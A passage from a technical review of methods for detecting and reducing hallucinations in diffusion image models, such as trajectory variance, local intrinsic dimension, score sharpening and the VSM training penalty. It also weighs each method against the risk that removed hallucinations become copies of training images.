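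The example with two training points and a slope capped at K = 2 shows why this works. A sample in the gap doubles its distance from zero each time the noise halves. If its positions at three successive noise levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the estimates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and V is 0.06. For a sample that has reached a training point, all three estimates are 1 and V is zero.

Aithal and colleagues tested V as a filter on four datasets:

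| Dataset | Hallucinations removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands (130 labelled images) | 80% | 81% |

The value of such a filter depends on how common hallucinations are. In the Simple Shapes images, it would reduce the share of hallucinations from about 5% to 0.3%. Among the labelled hands, it would reduce the share with missing or extra fingers from 31% to about 10%.

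*When to Lock Attention* (2026) later used the same variance for video. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict how an environment responds to actions. It finds that movement of the clean estimate between steps predicts hallucinations, and that hallucinations are most common where training data are sparse.

The variance V measures fluctuation during generation, so it misses hallucinations that form without unusual fluctuation. If the slope in the gap is exactly 1, a sample there never moves and V is zero. The same problem arises when a network restores each pixel of a parity image separately. Every pixel settles on black or white in the same way whether or not the finished image satisfies the parity rule, so V cannot separate valid images from invalid ones.

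Instability also occurs when models copy training images, not only when they hallucinate. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports that prompts which make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images push its sampling paths outside their normal range.

### Filtering the data for the next model

Hallucinations can accumulate when researchers train each new model only on the previous one's output. Aithal and colleagues did this with the grid of 25 clusters, using 100,000 samples per generation. By the 20th generation, the clusters had almost merged into one. On Simple Shapes, the hallucination rate grew exponentially.

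To slow this down, they generated more samples than the next model needed and discarded those with the highest variance. On both datasets, this left fewer hallucinations in every generation than discarding samples at random. They also tested handwritten digits, keeping 60,000 of 65,000 images in each generation. FID still worsened over the generations, but more slowly than when they discarded images at random.

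The comparison with random filtering shows that the choice of samples matters, not just their number. But the experiment did not measure copying, and a copy with a stable path would always pass the filter.

### Counting the directions in which a sample can vary

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, by Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, examines the region around a finished sample instead of the path that produced it. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of independent ways in which a sample can change slightly and still be something the model would generate. For the disk images that vary in position, size and two brightness values, samples from a perfect model would have an LID of five.

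The denoising error gives an estimate of this number. Suppose the model's outputs near a sample x₀ form a flat surface. If someone adds a little noise to x₀, the denoiser removes the part that points away from the surface. It cannot remove the part along the surface, because that part leads to another plausible output. Each direction along the surface contributes σ² to the squared error, so at low noise

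LID(x₀) ≈ E‖D(x₀ + σn; σ) − x₀‖² / σ²

Sobieski and colleagues found higher values for hallucinated hands than for correct ones. They argue that the model has learned extra directions of variation, such as the number of fingers, which never varies in the training photographs.

The two-point example suggests another possible reason. With K = 2, a sample can end at 0.8, but the denoiser maps inputs near 0.8 to 1. At σ = 0.01, the squared error is 0.04, which gives an estimated dimension of 400, although the data have one dimension. A high estimate can therefore mean that denoising the sample again would change it, rather than that the sample has many directions of variation.

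On 128 generated hands, LID separated correct from hallucinated samples better than trajectory variance did. The researchers also tested instability, which is how much the output varies when the starting noise changes slightly. The table gives results on four other datasets as the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct sample, so 0.5 is chance.

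| Dataset | Trajectory variance | Instability | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

All three detectors are weak here. The trajectory variance result on Simple Shapes also conflicts with the earlier study, where the detector removed 95% of hallucinations while keeping 95% of good samples, which implies an area of at least 0.90. The two studies used different networks, and the newer model hallucinated about five times as often. The detector's performance evidently depends heavily on the model.

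### Lowering the dimension during sampling

Sobieski and colleagues also use LID to correct samples before they are finished. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, replaces the score at a few low noise levels with

score − λ∇LID(D(x; σ))

where λ sets the strength of the correction. At each of these levels, the method takes the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image, adds noise to it 32 times, measures the denoising error, and moves the sample in the direction that reduces the error. It skips samples whose LID is already low compared with a reference set.

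| Dataset | Hallucinations, standard sampling | With Intrinsic Quenching |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% | 9.0% |
| Human faces | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Animal faces | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3% | 10.2% |
| Simple Shapes | 25.8% | 9.4% |

The improvement on animal faces is within the margin of error. On hands, none of the earlier correction methods in the comparison got below 25.8%. Two machine learning researchers labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them, but each method's images always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the researchers could have learned to recognise the best one.

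The method is slow. With 32 noise samples, it raised the sampling time for hands from 2.8 to 19 seconds, although using two samples took only 3.9 seconds and still reduced hallucinations to 13.5%. It also transfers less easily to large models. On 64 images of hands from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL, the hallucination rate fell from 77% to 53%, and no single setting worked for every kind of error. A correct hand against a detailed background can have the same LID as a six-fingered hand against a plain one.

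The researchers also reconstructed brain scans from simulated low-dose X-ray measurements and used a separate network to detect bleeding in them. The network's average precision was 0.27 on scans reconstructed with standard sampling, 0.31 with Intrinsic Quenching, and 0.38 on the real scans.

The study does not report a copy rate, which matters because low LID is also a known sign of memorisation. Sobieski and colleagues describe LID as a measure of creativity, with copies at the low end and hallucinations at the high end. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier work linking memorisation to an LID near zero.

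A denoiser might return the nearest training point when its input is close to −1 or +1, but return the input unchanged in the middle of the gap between them. Its samples would then have an LID of 0 at the training points and 1 in the middle. Lowering LID would remove hallucinations if the population consists of two tight clusters, but would turn valid new samples into copies if the population fills the whole interval.

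An experiment on the grid of 25 clusters confirmed this risk. When the researchers applied the correction to every sample, it squeezed each cluster almost to a single point. Skipping samples with low LID largely restored the spread. In images of hands, the correct samples stayed as varied as those of other methods, but a varied set can still contain many copies.

### Sharpening the score during sampling

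Since an overly smooth score leaves samples in the gaps between clusters, another approach is to sharpen it. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, change the score s during sampling to

s_new = s − αs″

where s″ is the second derivative and α sets the strength. Between two clusters, the score has roughly the shape of tanh(ku), where u is the distance from the midpoint. The second derivative of this curve has the opposite sign to the curve itself, so subtracting it strengthens the push away from the midpoint. For images, the method estimates the sum of the second derivatives (the Laplacian) from a few random changes to the input.

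With 100,000 samples each, the number between clusters fell from 250 to 28 on a line and from 1,627 to 365 on a plane. The results for 1,000 images of shapes were less encouraging:

| Kind of image | Standard score | Sharpened score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Unknown shape | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Blank and mostly noise | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Good | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Chandran and colleagues count only repeated shapes as hallucinations. Under the density definition, all three kinds of faulty image are hallucinations, and their total share rose from 7.9% to 8.0%. The method moved samples from one invalid region to another.

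### A training penalty for smooth scores

Bhosale and colleagues try to sharpen the score during training instead. Their method, Variance-Guided Score Modulation (VSM), adds a penalty to the training loss:

L_VSM = E[1/(‖J‖² + η)]

J is the Jacobian of the score, which contains the score's slopes in all directions, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is larger where the score is flatter. Its weight increases as the noise falls, because the hallucinations form late in sampling.

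The full Jacobian J is too large to compute for images, so the researchers replace it with a diagonal matrix. They use a type of diffusion model that also predicts a variance v for each pixel at each denoising step, and the matrix's entries are −1/v. Reducing the penalty therefore means predicting smaller variances.

This is a rough substitute because it drops a constant. In the derivation, the slope of the score is approximately −1/v plus a constant that depends on the noise added at that step. Where the log density is flat, the two terms cancel and the true slope is zero, but −1/v alone still gives a steep slope.

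To test the method, Bhosale and colleagues built two datasets that a program can check:

- **Cards** contains 94,000 images of four playing cards in a grid. The program checks that the symbols on each card match its value and colour.
- **ChessImages** contains chess positions. The program reads the pieces from the image and checks rules such as one king per side and no pawns on the first or last rank. It does not check whether a game could reach the position.

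These are the hallucination rates for models that work directly on pixels:

| Dataset | Standard model | With VSM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| ChessImages | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The researchers summarise these results as reductions of up to about 25%, meaning percentage points. The gains were smaller for latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images. On ChessImages, for example, the rate fell from 11.7% to 9.3%. The size of the effect on hands is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives different rates, 11.0% and 5.0%.

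It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from a sharper score. The predicted variance sets how much noise a random sampler adds at each step, so predicting a smaller variance could change the samples even if the score stayed the same. Running the trained models with a deterministic sampler, which ignores the predicted variance, would separate the two effects.

In another experiment on Cards, the researchers generated 15,000 images, added the valid ones to the training set, and trained a new model from scratch. After six rounds of this process, hallucinations had fallen from 8.0% to 1.1%. Unlike the recursive training described earlier, this process kept the original data and filtered the generated images with an exact rule check. The training set also grew each round, which can reduce hallucinations by itself. A control run with the same number of additional real cards would show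 how much the filtering contributed.

### Do the removed hallucinations become copies?

A sharper score could move samples towards individual training examples as well as towards clusters. With two training points, raising the cap on the score's slope removes nearly all samples from the gap between them, but every sample removed becomes a copy. With thousands of training points per cluster, the same change would mostly produce valid new samples, because the score would still not be steep enough to separate neighbouring points.

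VSM's penalty rewards steepness of any kind, so it does not distinguish a narrow peak around one training image from an equally steep boundary between two clusters. Researchers studying copying recommend the opposite approach. Chandran and colleagues cite a method that penalises sharp peaks to prevent memorisation. *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proposes models that filter abrupt changes out of the score. After two million training steps on 2,048 CelebA faces, a standard model mostly produced copies, while the proposed model produced far fewer.

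Bhosale and colleagues measured the effect on copying with ChessImages. They counted the valid new boards among 190,000 samples from each model:

| Model | Valid new boards | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60,842 | 32.0% |
| With predicted variances | 69,950 | 36.8% |
| With predicted variances and VSM | 77,421 | 40.7% |

VSM therefore turned at least some hallucinations into valid new boards. Predicting variances, without the penalty, produced more than half of the gain over the standard model. The researchers also sorted boards from a latent diffusion model into all three categories, and report that VSM produced fewer invalid boards and a larger share of valid new ones.

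Subtracting the hallucination and valid-new-board rates from 100% does not give the copy rates for the models in the table, because the hallucination rates come from a separate sample of only 600 images per model. For the standard model, the hallucination rate (71%) and the share of valid new boards (32%) already add up to more than 100%.

ChessImages is also an easy test because it is large, and copying starts later with more data. The risk of copying should be greater with small datasets, where VSM has some of its best results. With a quarter of the Simple Shapes data, VSM reduced hallucinations from 89.7% to 20.5%, but the paper gives no copy rate for that experiment. Cards would be less suitable for measuring copies. The researchers count only about 100,000 valid combinations in it, so even a perfect model would often repeat one from the training set.

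Some indirect evidence comes from a score called FLD, which combines fidelity, variety and novelty. Calculated on valid samples only, it improved on every dataset in the main comparison. Heavy copying should worsen the score, but better fidelity could hide a moderate increase in copying.

### Hallucinations after reinforcement fine-tuning

Developers often train an image generator further after it has learned from real images. One way is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model generates several images for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this fine-tuning can increase visual hallucinations in FLUX.1 dev. They had a vision-language model rate unnatural sharpness, irrelevant details and grid patterns from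 0 to 5. The average rating rose from 0.66 before fine-tuning to 2.04 with one common method and 2.21 with another.

These ratings measure artefacts and clutter, not whether an image lies outside a known population, so they cannot be compared with the hallucination rates above. Smoothing between training examples is also an insufficient explanation, because this stage of training uses no real images.

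Tan and colleagues propose two causes. First, all the images for a prompt often start from the same noise, so they share a layout and differ mainly in details. Training compares these images only with each other, so anything they share cancels out. If every image in a group showed a hand with six fingers, the update would not discourage the sixth finger. Second, the update pulls the network towards the random noise that happened to occur in high-scoring samples, which makes its predictions less consistent from one step to the next.

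The proposed remedy alternates between shared and independent starting noise and penalises inconsistent predictions. It reduced the two ratings to 1.26 and 1.68, still well above the original 0.66. Stopping the first method early instead gave a worse rating of 2.39. A model can therefore acquire new visual errors after its original training, and stopping that training early to avoid copying would not prevent them.

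### Could a detector become a training signal?

The tests of trajectory variance, LID and Laplacian sharpening used finished models. Aithal and colleagues followed hallucinations across successive models rather than across checkpoints of one model. During training, Sule and colleagues tracked loss curvature and Verma and colleagues tracked the direction of the score, but both groups were looking for copying.

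A parity experiment would be a good first test of the detectors, because a program can count hallucinations, copies and valid new samples at every checkpoint. The detectors would probably fail before τ_rule, when valid and invalid images should have equally stable paths and equally low LID. They might work better on the rule violations that return late in training, if those samples get stuck on the way to a training image.

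Average trajectory variance and average LID can both fall either because the model hallucinates less or because it copies more, so each checkpoint would still need a separate check for copying. The detection threshold might also need recalibrating, because typical values for valid samples could change as the network improves.
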